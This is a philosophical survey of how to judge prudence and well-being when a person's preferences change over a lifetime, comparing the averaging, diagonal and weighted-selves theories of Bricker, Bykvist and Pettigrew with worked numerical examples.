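For Bricker, the prudent act is the one that would in fact turn out best for the person, whether or not they could have known it. The person's possible lives form a tree that branches at each choice, and each path through the tree is one complete life. Bricker assumes that nothing in these lives depends on chance, though adding probabilities would be fairly routine. At any time, the person has preferences among all the complete lives on the tree, including those they can no longer lead.

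### Averaging over the years

When a person's preferences at different times conflict, we can't just let the one they held longest win, because some preferences are stronger than others. Bricker therefore supposes that at each time the person gives every possible life a number, its utility, which shows how strongly they then favour it. The average of these numbers over all the years they live is the life's "timeless utility". If L is the life the person leads and M is the life they are judging, then:

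U(L, M) = (sum of the scores they give M in each year of L) ÷ (number of years in L)

Suppose the man who achieved all his youthful goals and later despised them rates his life at 80 for forty years and at −40 for his last twenty. Its timeless utility is (40 × 80 − 20 × 40) ÷ 60 = 40. His early success counts because failing to achieve the goals would have lowered his younger self's scores and therefore the average.

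Adding up the scores would rank lives the same way as averaging them if all lives were equally long. To show why the choice matters when they aren't, Bricker describes a man who has had a successful life and now has incurable cancer. He can live through a last year of mental and physical deterioration, or end his life now. He has always thought, and always will think, that prolonging life in that condition has no value. In every year of either life, he rates the longer life at 100 and the shorter one at 101.

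| | Years lived | His rating of that life each year | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 51 | 100 | 5,100 | 100 |
| Shorter life | 50 | 101 | 5,050 | 101 |

The longer life has the higher total, although he does not prefer it at any moment in either life. The extra year adds 100 points even though he considers it worthless, because during that year he still thinks well of his life as a whole. Averaging avoids this result.

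However, averaging has a similar fault. In *The (Im)possibility of Prudence*, Moreno credits Bricker with addressing lives of unequal length, a problem most writers on prudence ignore, but objects that adding good years to a life can lower its average. Moreno compares a short life at a level of 90 with a longer one that starts at 100 and continues at 5. The longer life is better for as long as the short one lasts and is still good afterwards, but its average is lower.

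The objection still applies even though Moreno's numbers represent how well off a person is at each time, while Bricker's represent what the person then thinks of the whole life. Suppose a man could die at fifty or live to seventy. Up to fifty, he rates the longer life at 100 and the shorter one at 90. If he lives on, he becomes less enthusiastic about both, and rates the longer life at 5 and the shorter one at 0. The longer life then averages about 73, and the shorter one averages 90. He would always prefer to live to seventy, but on Bricker's theory it would be prudent to die at fifty. Bricker rejected the total because it overrode a preference the man held all his life, and the average also overrides such a preference here.

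Another problem with the total is that it can be higher for three years of agony followed by an enormously long life that is barely worth living than for three years of bliss. Perhaps that is tolerable, since the person who suffers also gets the extra years, but Moreno finds it odd that prudence should require anyone to choose the agony. Moreno also proves that no ranking of lives satisfies six conditions that each look reasonable, including that improving a life's existing years and adding good ones never makes it worse. So any method will have some unwelcome results, and the cancer case gives us less reason to prefer the average than it first seems to.

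### Whose preferences decide between lives

Once a person has timeless preferences, it may seem obvious that the prudent life is the one that satisfies them best. But a different choice might have given the person different timeless preferences, so the idea can mean two things. Bricker calls them Analysis 1 and Analysis 2:

- Analysis 1: life L is prudent if U(L, L) is at least as high as U(L, M) for every available life M.
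- Analysis 2: life L is prudent if U(L, L) is at least as high as U(M, M) for every available life M.

Under Analysis 1, we judge every life by the preferences the person actually has over their lifetime. Under Analysis 2, we judge each life by the preferences the person would have if they led it. Analysis 1 resembles the test of being glad you did something, except that you have to be glad on average over your whole life.

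Bricker argues against Analysis 1 with the example of a pill that someone can take at the beginning of his life. The pill would make him the willing slave of a wicked master, and he would never make a free choice again. His life would be miserable, with a negative utility by his own timeless preferences. The pill would also make him prefer whatever actually happens to anything that might have happened instead. If he refuses it, his life will have a positive utility by the preferences he has in that life.

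Suppose that as a slave he would rate his life at −50 and every alternative at −60, and that if he stayed free he would rate his life at 30. According to Analysis 1, taking the pill is prudent, because −50 is the highest number in the slave's row. Under Analysis 2 we compare −50 with 30, so he should refuse. Bricker adds that a whole race of people might be born with this bias towards the actual. They could still make imprudent choices, but Analysis 1 would not count any of their choices as imprudent.

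The second case concerns a would-be philosopher who can either take his only job offer, a teaching position in the Black Hills of northeastern Wyoming, or drive a taxi in New York. He now hates the idea of living in the country, and he would go on hating it as a taxi driver. But if he moved, he would soon prefer the sound of cattle to car horns, and rodeos to symphonies. Judged by the timeless preferences he would have in each life, he would be far more satisfied with Wyoming than with New York. If he stays, Analysis 1 supports that choice, because as a taxi driver he ranks Wyoming near the bottom, but under Analysis 2 he should go.

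Bricker concludes that it doesn't matter how the philosopher would have felt about Wyoming if he had never gone there. Bykvist draws the same conclusion and, in *Jagträd och välfärd* (2018; roughly, "Self-trees and welfare"), names Bricker's paper as an early inspiration. But in Bricker's theory, how the philosopher felt before he moved still counts. The years he spent disliking the idea of Wyoming are part of the life in which he moves, so they lower that life's average. If he had only a few years left to enjoy the rodeos, they might lower it enough to make the taxi the better choice. Bricker mentions that one could leave out past preferences, which would matter most for the dying author who no longer wants fame.

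The theory gives clear answers to several of the earlier cases:

- In the marriage grid, attitudes stay constant within each life, so no averaging is necessary. The married person rates their life at −2 and the single person rates theirs at 6, so staying single is prudent.
- The Unhappy Parent values parenthood at 128 before adopting and at 12 afterwards. If they adopt at thirty and live to eighty, the average is 55.5, compared with 120 for a child-free life.
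- Steven should take the drug that makes him like the cold, because he will then be happier with a life in Fargo.
- Faith should probably become an astronaut. She would be equally content in either job, but if she takes the pill, her life will also include years in which she wanted something else.

Bricker thus agrees with Dorsey about Faith without excluding the preferences that a choice creates, which is what caused the trouble over Steven.

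A single choice seldom settles a whole life, so Bricker also counts an individual act as prudent if it keeps open the best life still available. This seems too optimistic about what people will do next. Suppose a student's best possible life is as a surgeon, but if she enrols in medical school she will drop out with large debts. Enrolling keeps the best life open because she could finish, so it counts as prudent even though she will drop out.

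### The complacency pill

Analysis 2 can handle the slavery pill because that pill changes how the man ranks lives without making him like his own. Bricker's complacency pill is harder. Whoever takes it becomes completely satisfied with their life from then on, whatever happens, and gives every available life a high score. Someone who doesn't take it will always find such artificial contentment abhorrent. Bricker stipulates that the timeless preferences of the person who takes it would be better satisfied, so Analysis 2 seems to imply that they should take it. Bricker thinks most of us would want some limit on how far a person can prudently tamper with their own mind.

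The averaging step sets a partial limit. Suppose a person would rate an ordinary life at 50 every year. They would rate a life with the pill at −60 before taking it and at 100 afterwards, and they will live to eighty either way. If they take the pill at forty, that life averages only 20, so they should refuse. But if they take it at twenty, it averages 60, so they should take it. The verdict depends on how many years they spend despising the pill before taking it, and that hardly explains what is wrong with taking it.

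### Giving every possible self a vote

One way to avoid endorsing the pill would be to evaluate each life by adding up the timeless utilities that all of a person's possible selves give it. Bricker calls this Analysis 0. Most of those selves would despise a life of drugged contentment, so that life would get a low total.

Bricker rejects the idea because it gives authority to some very poor judges. For every mistake you might have made, some possible version of you made it, and some possible versions of you never did anything right. Bricker sees no reason to care what such versions of you would think of your life.

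An example from Bykvist shows that the problem remains even if all the judges are equally rational and well informed. Suppose you would feel neutral about a first life and strongly favour a second, whichever of the two you led. The second is clearly better for you. Now add a third life you could have led, in which you would have had different tastes:

| | First life | Second life |
|---|---|---|
| Judged if you lead the first | 0 | 20 |
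| Judged if you lead the second | 0 | 20 |
| Judged if you lead the third | 50 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 45 |

The first life now wins because of the opinion of someone you would never be in either of the lives under comparison.

Bricker treats disagreement between a person's preferences at different times differently from disagreement between the preferences they would have in different possible lives. He holds that prudence depends on a person's identity over time, and he sees no similar reason to combine preferences across possible lives.

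### Is so great a change like death?

Bricker's own answer to the complacency pill is that the contented person it produces might not be you. A sharp enough break in a person's preferences is "tantamount to death", so taking the pill would be a kind of suicide. Analysis 2 would then recommend it only to someone who would rather not exist than live any of their possible futures. Bricker suspects that identity comes in degrees, and accepts that a full theory would have to include those degrees in the calculation.

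This reply is hard to combine with the Wyoming case. The philosopher's attitudes to country living also change extensively, and Bricker needs him to survive the move so that he can enjoy the result. Pointing out that his tastes change gradually doesn't seem to help, because the pill could also be taken in small doses over ten years. There would then be no sharp break, but the contented person at the end would be just as troubling.

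*Well-Being, the Self, and Radical Change* (Hawkins, 2019) raises a further difficulty with the case of Sharon, a talented painter with recurrent major depression, which she has come to see as something she must endure to be creative. A medication would end the depression, but it would also alter her personality and lead her to give up her artistic career. She would find other work just as fulfilling, accomplish more in it, and be able to keep up loving relationships. She doesn't want to change in this way now, but afterwards she would consider it an excellent choice. Hawkins thinks it plausible that the change would be good for her, and argues that we can't separate good radical changes from bad ones by asking whether the person keeps their identity.

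If a large enough change in values is like death, Sharon may have good reason to refuse the medication. If she would survive the change, we need another explanation of what is wrong with the complacency pill. The obvious one is that the pill makes people content with anything, whereas Sharon would still care how her life went after taking the medication.

*The Desire Machine* develops an explanation of this kind for its own machine, which would make people want whatever happens and leave them no motive to act. Forrester first considers a rule that people should change their desires only in ways that make them more coherent, starting from the desires they already have. But this rule, like judging by earlier desires, would condemn much of growing up. It would also show only that people shouldn't enter the machine, not that they would be worse off inside it. Forrester proposes instead that satisfying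 a desire benefits us more if its object is worth wanting. The machine would make people want all the injustice in the world, and on this view satisfying that desire would do them little good.

Forrester's proposal is probably a better explanation of why the pill repels us than the comparison with death. But it has the drawback, as Forrester acknowledges, of relying on a standard beyond the person's own desires. Bricker wanted to judge a person's prudence entirely by their own idea of what is good. Anyone who keeps to that aim may have to accept that taking the pill is sometimes prudent.

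### Putting the scores on one scale

Both steps of the theory compare numbers from different rows of the attitude grid, so they need a common scale. Averaging requires one scale, with one zero point, for all the years of a life. Analysis 2 also assumes that the scores of different possible selves are on that scale. Analysis 1 doesn't need this further assumption, because all its scores come from a single life.

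The Wyoming case shows how much depends on the second assumption. Suppose the philosopher would rate his life at 70 in Wyoming and at 40 as a taxi driver in New York. If we double all the taxi driver's scores, his preferences stay the same, but his life now scores 80 and New York ranks above Wyoming. Unless something fixes the scale, there is no fact about which life is more prudent.

Bricker admits that the precision of the numbers is "somewhat bogus", since no amount of evidence about a real person would single out one set of them. But Bricker argues that the second assumption is no more serious than the first, because a person can change as much within one life as they differ from one possible life to another. That seems right, although someone who doubts that we can compare a convert's fervour with his earlier indifference will see it as a reason to reject both assumptions. Pettigrew's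 *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) devotes a chapter to whether such comparisons are possible. A sceptic could dismiss the complacency pill, since the contented person's high scores would no longer show that their life was better than the one they gave up, but would also have to abandon the verdict that the philosopher should move to Wyoming.

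## Bykvist: judging each life by the attitudes held while living it

Bykvist argues that even a modest idea about agreement between a person's possible selves contradicts another idea that most preference theorists accept. The modest idea is that if a person would prefer the same life whichever one they led, there seems to be no need to compare scores from different lives, which might appeal to someone who doubts that those scores share a scale.

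### The inconsistency argument

The argument's first principle is that a life is good for you if and only if you would favour it while living it. The principle requires favouring because preferring something to its absence isn't enough to make it good. You presumably prefer not having a headache to having one, but you may be neutral about not having one. If the preference were enough, you could improve your life by acquiring new aversions and then avoiding what you had become averse to.

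The second principle, which Bykvist calls Dominance, is that one life is better for you than another if you would prefer it whichever of the two you led. This is the grid that causes the trouble:

| | First life | Second life |
|---|---|---|
| Judged if you lead the first | 0 | −2 |
| Judged if you lead the second | 8 | 6 |

The contradiction takes four steps:

1. You would be neutral about the first life while living it, so it is not good for you.
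2. You would favour the second life while living it, so it is good for you.
3. You can't be better off in a life that isn't good for you than in one that is, so the first life is not better for you than the second.
4. But you would prefer the first life whichever you led (0 beats −2, and 8 beats 6), so by Dominance it is better for you.

The argument needs only the order of the numbers within each row and whether they are above or below zero, so refusing to compare strengths of feeling across lives doesn't avoid it. Adding a test of real worth doesn't avoid it either, since the two lives could again be equally worthy. In *Can Unstable Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?*, Bykvist (2010) again argues that unstable preferences threaten a theory with inconsistency, which is worse than having no stable standard.

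### Escapes that Bykvist rejects

One way to avoid the problem is to make every verdict relative to a standpoint. Neither life is good for you relative to your attitudes in the first life, but both are relative to your attitudes in the second. The first life is better from either standpoint. These verdicts are consistent, but as with youth and old age, they give you no single answer about whether each life is good for you.

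Another option is to use only the preferences you actually have. If these are the preferences you have after choosing, the best life again depends on which one you choose. We could instead judge every life, including those nobody led, by the preferences people have in the real world. Suppose the philosopher went to Oxford, and rates life there at 0 and life as a Swedish fiddler at −2. Had he moved to Sweden, he would have rated Oxford at 6 and Sweden at 8. By the real-world standard, the fiddler's life would have been bad for him, although he would have loved it. This gives up much of the appeal of a preference theory, which is meant to adapt to the kind of person someone becomes. The standard also can't compare two possible lives for a child whom a couple never had, since that child has no actual preferences.

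Economists may be more inclined to drop the first principle and talk only about better and worse. They could then keep Dominance and say that the first life in the grid is better, even though it would leave you cold and you would like the second. They might add that you would regret leading the second life, and that avoiding regret matters more than giving you something you favour. Bykvist answers with a case in which nobody regrets anything:

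| | First life | Second life |
|---|---|---|
| Judged if you lead the first | −20 | −20 |
| Judged if you lead the second | 20 | 20 |

You would be indifferent between these lives whichever you led, so a theory based only on comparisons implies that they are equally good. Yet you would detest the first if you led it, and love the second if you led that. Dominance can also rank three lives in a cycle, with the first above the second, the second above the third, and the third above the first.

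Adding up the columns gives the same bad answer here, because both columns total 0. It also requires deciding whose attitudes to include. Including every attitude you could possibly have does not work, since every possible favouring is matched by an equally strong possible disfavouring. Including only the selves you could become means counting the third self from Bricker's discussion, whose tastes reversed the ranking of two lives that self would never lead.

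### McKerlie on regret

If the columns don't help, we might use the rows, and count both how you feel about the life you have and how you feel about the lives you missed. In *Comments on Krister Bykvist 'Prudence for Changing Selves'*, McKerlie (2007) broadly accepts that you should create whichever future self will have more wellbeing, but disagrees with Bykvist about what that wellbeing includes. In McKerlie's example, which Bykvist discusses, someone is satisfied with their career but deeply regrets that they never managed to write a book that did justice to their best ideas. That regret surely matters to how well their life has gone.

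A simple version of the view starts with the score you give your own life and, if you rate some other life higher, subtracts the gap between the two. Suppose you would rate your own life at 5 in either of two lives, but would rate the alternative at 2 in the first and at 10 in the second. The first life keeps its score of 5 and the second drops to 0, which is a sensible way to break the tie, since you would regret only the second.

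The trouble starts when we add a third life:

| | First life | Second life | Third life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged if you lead the first | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Judged if you lead the second | 0 | 20 | 100 |

The first life now scores 0 − 20 = −20, and the second scores 20 − 80 = −60. So the second life is worse, even though you would love it while living it and would prefer it to the first whichever of the two you lived. It scores lower only because you would long for a third life, which might not even be possible. Giving regret a weight below a third would make the second life score higher again. But for any fixed weight above zero, we can raise the 100 until the second life scores lower.

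Bykvist's main reply is that this counts regret twice. The numbers represent attitudes to whole lives, and the frustrated author's attitude to their life already reflects both the satisfying career and the unwritten book. His reply seems right about regret that a person feels.

McKerlie also suggests counting frustrated preferences themselves, whether or not the person feels the frustration. Even your favourite life would then contain many frustrations, such as your preference for the second-best life over the third-best. We could count only preferences for lives that you rank above your own. Bykvist sees no harm in these either if they cause no regret, since missing out on something good isn't the same as suffering something bad. That is less persuasive, because many preference theorists believe an unfulfilled wish can be bad for someone who never finds out about it. But if the wish is for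 a whole different life, the person has presumably taken it into account in judging the one they have.

### The diagonal rule

Bykvist keeps the first principle and gives up Dominance. He counts each possible self's attitudes only towards the life that self would lead, which in the grid means using only the cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. One life is better for you than another if you would favour it more, or disfavour it less, while living it than you would the other while living that one. A life you would favour is better than one you would be neutral about, which in turn is better than one you would disfavour.

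In the grid that caused the contradiction, the diagonal numbers are 0 and 6, so the second life is better for you. This is surprising because both of your possible selves prefer the first life. But the self who rates the first life at 8 is living the second, and you would rate the first life at 0 if you lived it.

The rule also settles the choice between Oxford and Sweden, even though the philosopher would be glad of either. On the numbers above, he would be neutral about his life in Oxford and would love his life in Sweden, so he should become a fiddler.

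The rule agrees with Bricker's Analysis 2 on the marriage case and Pettigrew's Unhappy Parent, and the two theories look very similar when attitudes stay constant throughout each life. Bykvist adds an explicit role for the zero point, so even a sceptic about common scales can say that a life you would like is better than one you would dislike, without measuring either feeling. That is enough for the marriage case, the career case and the grid behind the contradiction. The Unhappy Parent has a positive attitude to either life, so in that case we also need to know that the 120 for a child-free life is a stronger feeling than the 12 for life as a parent.

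We often make such comparisons, as when we say that one person loves their partner more than another person loves theirs. They may also reduce to comparisons of preference. Suppose that favouring something means preferring it to something you are indifferent to. Then how strongly you favour it is how strongly you prefer it to that other thing, and anyone who compares the strength of different selves' preferences already accepts such comparisons. A theorist who talks only of preferences would therefore need a scale too, though this argument doesn't supply one.

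The rule has more difficulty with machines and pills that produce contentment. *The Desire Machine* cites a version of it as a step towards accepting the machine, since a person living in the machine would rate that life very highly. Bykvist assumes that every attitude in the grid is rational and autonomous, so he could perhaps exclude attitudes that a machine has installed. But he would then have to explain why a machine undermines autonomy more than growing up in a particular family does, and the diagonal rule doesn't help with that.

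### Comparing periods within one life

In *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, Bykvist applies the rule to periods of a single life. A period is good for you if you favour it during that period, and the more you favour it, the better it is. In the case of youth and old age, the diagonal numbers are 4 and 2, so both periods are good and youth is better. The old man's preference for old age doesn't change this, because he didn't have that preference when he was young.

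One argument for this is that what is good for a person must resonate with them. Peter Railton held that they must be able to find it at least somewhat compelling or attractive. Ben Bradley adds that something can go well for you at a time only if it resonates with you at that time. If you feel nothing for a period of your life while living through it, it is hard to see how admiring it at other times could make it go well for you then.

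The rule also works when a person can't imagine or remember another period of life. A child may be too young to understand adult life, and the adult may have forgotten childhood. Two cells of the grid are then blank, but the rule doesn't use them. So even if Paul is right that people can't evaluate some experiences beforehand, we can still say which period was better, although the rule won't help them predict it.

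What exactly is good for you when you favour something and it happens? There are three main answers, and they come apart when you have a wish about some other time in your life:

| Version | What is good for you | When a fulfilled wish about another time benefits you |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude version | Your favouring, because its object comes about | When you have the wish |
| Object version | The thing you favour, because you favour it | When the thing happens |
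| Satisfaction version | The combination of the favouring and its object | At neither time, though it can improve your life as a whole |

All three are compatible with the diagonal rule if we count only your attitudes to the period you are in. Bykvist thinks that adding up only these attitudes would wrongly leave out people's wishes about the order of events. For example, people want to work hard before they get recognition, and they would rather a relationship started badly and ended well than the reverse.

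Three cases show how hard it is to say when fulfilling such wishes benefits a person. In the first, a child growing up in adversity longs for a fulfilling future and eventually gets it. The attitude version implies that this makes the childhood less bad, although nothing in it was fulfilling. In the second, an author finishes her life's work and falls into a coma just before it is published. The object version implies that the time she spends in the coma is good for her. In the third, which comes from McKerlie, an artist is too depressed to value her success when she has it but appreciates it years later. Here the object version would imply that her later appreciation makes the years of depression better. In all three cases, getting what they wanted, or coming to value what they had, seems to make the person's life better without making those particular years better.

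The arithmetic gives a more general objection. Here is a life that starts badly and gets better:

| | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Judged in the earlier period | −2 | 2 |
| Judged in the later period | −4 | 4 |

The attitude version adds up each row, so both periods score 0 and the scores show no improvement. If we swap the 2 and the −4, the object version has the same problem, because it adds up each column. Yet in both lives the person goes from disliking their life to liking it. On the satisfaction version, both lives improve, because the two periods score −2 and 4.

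On this version, Bykvist counts satisfied wishes about other times as a good of the whole life. This good has either no date or a scattered one, made up of the time of the wish and the time of its object. The artist, for example, rates the early period at −1 while living it and the later one at 1. These cancel out, so her later appreciation of the early years could make her life good overall. The same idea gives a partial reply to Bricker's complacency pill, since a person's earlier horror at drugged contentment would count against the life as a whole, though not against the contented years.

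Bykvist suggests that how much an attitude would count may depend on how long the person had it, how they came to have it, how closely connected they are psychologically to their self at the other time, and whether its object is worth wanting. He doesn't propose a formula, so the theory can often rank two periods but not two whole lives.

### Moreno's objection

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, argues that the diagonal rule answers neither of the questions we might be asking about a period. Moreno gives Nagel's case these numbers:

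| | Youth | Old age |
|---|---|---|
| Judged in youth | 10 | −5 |
| Judged in old age | −3 | 7 |

The three versions then give different scores:

| Version | Youth | Old age | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude version (rows) | 10 − 5 = 5 | −3 + 7 = 4 | 9 |
| Object version (columns) | 10 − 3 = 7 | −5 + 7 = 2 | 9 |
| Satisfaction version (diagonal) | 10 | 7 | 17 |

To explain what the rows and columns measure, Moreno replaces the two periods with a watch and a ring that you own all your life. When you are young you love the watch and dislike the ring, and when you are old the reverse is true. Adding up a row measures how well your possessions suit you at one stage of life, such as youth. Adding up a column measures how good one possession, such as the watch, is for you over your whole life. Both measures answer sensible questions, but we tend to confuse the questions when they are about periods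 of time, because a period is both something you have attitudes about and the time when you have them. Moreno suggests that the rows show when you are better off, and the columns show which period is better for you.

Now suppose you own the watch only in youth and the ring only in old age. The young person's −5 for the ring could mean that they would hate to wear one now. Then the two selves don't disagree, since the young person may be happy for the old one to have a ring. Or it could mean that the young person minds that they will own a ring in old age. Moreno thinks the diagonal rule appeals to us because we imagine the first kind of attitude. Someone who loves grapes but expects to stop liking them probably doesn't care whether they will eat grapes at eighty. But if the young person does mind, their wish is frustrated, and it seems arbitrary to ignore that wish when judging how well off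 they are.

This explains well why many cases seem easy, and it resembles the earlier point about the diner and his dessert. The attitudes in the grid are meant to be unconditional, but readers may well forget this when they consult their intuitions.

Moreno's answer to the life that starts badly and gets better is less convincing. By rows, the person is equally well off in both periods, though by columns the later period is better for them (6 against −6). Moreno imagines the young self explaining that the hope of better times made life worth living. But the person has this hope in youth, and it would have comforted them just as much if the better times had never come. The −2 should also include the hope already, because it represents the young person's attitude to everything in their life at the time. Adding the hope again repeats the double counting that spoiled the formula for regret.

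Whether we need both sums matters more than how we word the distinction. Bykvist treats "better for" and "better off" as equivalent except when one of the options is never existing, and Moreno is willing to use other terms. Moreno gives an example for each sum. Suppose you want to comfort someone during the period when they are worst off. Moreno would look for the lowest row. But if the row is low partly because of a wish about something forty years away, and the person has no idea the wish will be frustrated, there is nothing to comfort them about. You would do better to look for the period in which they like their life least, which you can find from the diagonal.

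The other example is deciding whether to create a person with an extra period in their life, and with it an extra self. Moreno holds that the column for the extra period gives exactly the difference it makes to lifetime wellbeing, but this is true only if the extra self has no feelings about the earlier periods. With Moreno's own numbers, a life consisting only of youth would score 10. Old age adds the young person's −5, the old person's 7, and the old person's −3 about their youth, which brings the total down to 9. The extra period therefore makes the life worse by 1, although its column comes to 2.

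Bykvist does not seem to have replied in print. He would probably concede that a wish about another time matters, but deny that it has to affect the person's welfare at the time of the wish. Suppose a man cares about honesty at twenty and has become a cheat by sixty. On the attitude version, he was worse off at twenty than he could have known. It seems more natural to say that he was fine at twenty and that his life as a whole went worse than he had wanted.

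For someone choosing between whole lives, the date matters less than the weight given to attitudes about other times. Moreno's totals include these attitudes at full weight, which is why the life in Nagel's case comes to 9. With a smaller weight, its value on the satisfaction version could be anywhere between 9 and 17, so a choice between it and a life worth 13 would depend entirely on the weight.

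## Pettigrew: a weighted average of past, present and future preferences

Bykvist leaves open how much a person's wishes about other times of life should count. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew gives each self's wishes a weight and leaves much of the weighting to the person choosing. The book offers a theory of rational choice, so how far it is also a theory of wellbeing is a separate question. It grew out of Pettigrew's struggle, over more than a decade, to decide whether to adopt a child.

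Pettigrew's main idea is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves, who may want different things. He likens the present self to a public official, who decides on behalf of the whole group now but will soon hand that power to a successor.

The present self should rely on its own beliefs about the facts. All the selves want their beliefs to be true, and a reasonable present self has already learned what it can from the earlier ones, so none of them can complain if it uses its own best estimate. They could complain if it used only its own values. The value of an option is therefore worked out in two steps:

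- Value of an outcome = the sum, over every self who exists in that outcome, of (the self's weight × the utility that self gives the outcome).
- Value of an option = the sum, over its possible outcomes, of (the outcome's probability if you choose the option × the outcome's value).

The weights within each outcome add up to 1, and each self rates the whole course of events, including the parts it won't live through.

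Separating facts from values keeps a past self's factual mistakes out of the average. Suppose a boy rated police work at 9 because he thought it was mostly car chases, and would have rated a desk job at 2. As a man, he knows that the police job on offer is a desk job. The average should then use 2 as the boy's rating of that job. Pettigrew gets this result by describing each outcome in so much detail that no further fact would change any self's rating of it. Without that requirement, the theory could recommend different choices depending on how much detail we included in describing the options.

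### How much depends on the weights

Suppose you are deciding whether to have children, and your values will stay as they are unless you become a parent:

| | Childless life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 8 | 4 |
| Later self, if childless | 8 | 4 |
| Later self, if a parent | Not needed | 10 |

We don't need the parent's opinion of the childless life because the parent never exists in that life. If we leave out past selves and give the present self weight w, the childless life is worth 8 and life as a parent is worth 4w + 10(1 − w), or 10 − 6w. The childless life scores higher if w is more than one third. With equal weights, for example, parenthood scores 7.

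Uncertainty makes parenthood less attractive here. If your present self has a weight of one quarter, parenthood is worth 8.5 if your values change and 4 if they don't. If you think there is a 70% chance they will change, its expected value is 0.7 × 8.5 + 0.3 × 4 = 7.15, and you should stay childless.

Several of the earlier theories correspond to particular choices of weights. Giving the present self all the weight produces Sidgwick's formula, and giving every year of life the same weight produces Bricker's comparison of lives by their own standards. With equal weights, if you will live to eighty and have always had your present values, parenthood averages 8.125 if you adopt at twenty-five but 7.75 if you adopt at thirty, so adopting five years later changes the answer. If the later self gets all the weight, the theory agrees with Bykvist's diagonal rule in cases like this one.

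In the marriage case, a person now rates married life at 8 and single life at 6, but would later rate their own marriage at −2. They should marry only if their present self has more than 80% of the weight. With less than 80%, marriage's weighted score falls below 6.

### Why not combine rankings instead?

We could combine the selves' rankings, as many voting systems do, and avoid putting numbers on people's feelings. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy all three of a set of conditions that look modest. If every self prefers one option to another, the combined ranking must too. No single self may always get its way. And the combined ranking of any two options must depend only on how the selves rank those two.

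Pettigrew is willing to drop the last condition, because the number of careers that someone ranks between two others roughly indicates how strongly they prefer one to the other. It is only a rough indication because two people may rank careers in the same order even if one loves police work and hardly cares for any other career, while the other loves five careers almost equally.

Suppose a person's three selves rate one career at 10, 4 and 7, and a second career at 1, 5 and 3. The first career has the higher average, 7 against 3. Another person's three selves rate the first career at 5, 1 and 6, and the second at 4, 10 and 4, so the second has the higher average, 6 against 4. In both cases, two selves prefer the first career and one prefers the second. A method that uses only rankings must therefore produce the same recommendation for both people, although it seems clear that their situations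 differ.

Pettigrew defends weighted averages over other ways of combining numbers, such as taking the median, with the principle that a compromise should not be further from people's views than it needs to be. Suppose one self rates two careers at 4 and 8, and another rates them at 10 and 2. If we take the higher rating for each career, we get 10 and 8, which is 6 units from each self's view when we plot the ratings as points on a plane. The simple average, 7 and 5, is only about 4.2 units from each. In general, if a compromise isn't a weighted average, some other compromise is closer to the view of every member of the group.

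The result depends on measuring distance in the ordinary geometrical way, for which Pettigrew gives a separate argument. It also doesn't favour any particular weights. More seriously, it applies only to a fixed group whose members all rate the same things. In the parenthood case, one group contains the self who became a parent and the other contains the self who stayed childless. The result supports averaging within each group, but we need a further reason to compare the first group's average rating of life as a parent with the second group's average rating of life without children. Bricker's argument against judging every life by the preferences a person actually has could supply that reason.

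The change of membership is also why the theory can go against a unanimous preference, as it does for the Unhappy Parent. Adopting would replace a self who values life highly with one who values it very little, so the theory recommends staying child-free if later selves get enough weight.

### Setting the weights

Pettigrew finds few purely rational limits on the weights, but argues for some that resemble moral duties. Because your decision affects your future selves, you owe them at least some weight, and perhaps much more to any it will affect especially heavily. A past self may have a claim on you because it made sacrifices from which you now benefit. Blandine, for example, spent years practising music, and studying so that she could support herself while she played in a band. She has now lost interest in music, but her studying has won her a place to read physics, and Pettigrew thinks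 she owes her earlier self something. These duties have exceptions, such as when you now find eating meat morally abhorrent and so needn't give any weight to a past self who valued it.

Once you have met these duties, you may favour the selves you feel closest to. Pettigrew takes this idea from Parfit, who thought that our concern for our future should depend on how much we will have in common with the person we become, for example in memories, beliefs and values. If you can't recognise yourself in the parent you would turn into, you may give that parent little weight, but you may also weight all your selves equally. Pettigrew doesn't think reason requires equal weighting, because it could alienate your present self from its own decisions.

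Letting people favour selves who share their values is questionable in a theory meant to settle conflicts between values. A committee chair who discounted the votes of members who disagreed with the chair would not really be acting on the committee's behalf. Pettigrew compares this favouritism to favouring our family and friends. But we don't usually care less about our children when they disagree with us, so the comparison better supports favouring selves who share our memories than selves who share our opinions.

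Susanne Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, makes a related objection. Fernando can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He wants to do this now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks Fernando should commit the money, but the formula supports this only if Fernando's present self gets enough weight. The reason for giving it that weight is that Fernando is closer to his present self than to his retired one.

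Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer the charities later. The same reasoning implies that she should commit the money to portraits. Burri finds it at least as reasonable for her to give her later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew could add this consideration to the list, but others could add different ones, and the formula itself would then offer little guidance.

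Burri still recommends the book, arguing that no work in decision theory could do much better. This defence is partly fair, since ordinary decision theory also needs people to supply their own probabilities and utilities. But in the parenthood case, people need to know whether their present self deserves more than a third of the weight. Few have any idea, even though most have some idea of how much they want a child.

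People's preferences about their own values, called higher-order preferences, might help to set the weights. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about frivolity. It would be natural for Giang to give extra weight to a future self who cares more about it. Pettigrew moves on because higher-order preferences solve only some cases. Someone who is happily childless, for example, may have no wish to start wanting children. Strohmaier's review (2021) suggests that readers may want more than the three pages the book first spends on these preferences, especially since they return in a later chapter.

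When one choice leads to a longer life than another, requiring the weights to add up to 1 means that an extra self who is fairly content can lower the average, as in Moreno's objection to Bricker. Pettigrew acknowledges that the requirement may be implausible in such cases, for the same reason that it seems wrong to judge a population by its average wellbeing.

### Comparing the strength of preferences between selves

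The sums above treat the parent's 10 and the present self's 8 as points on one scale. This is a substantial assumption because of how we measure each self's preferences. We assign any two numbers, say 0 and 100, to the worst and best outcomes. We then ask which gamble between those two the person finds as good as becoming a parent. If that gamble has a 70% chance of the best outcome, parenthood gets a utility of 70.

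But we could have started with −5 and 12 instead, just as we can measure temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. We can use the gambles to compare a self's preferences with one another, but not with another self's.

The result depends on both the unit and the zero point of the scale. The childless life has the higher weighted average if the present self has more than a third of the weight. Doubling all the parent's numbers would raise that threshold to three quarters, and adding 6 to them would raise it to two thirds.

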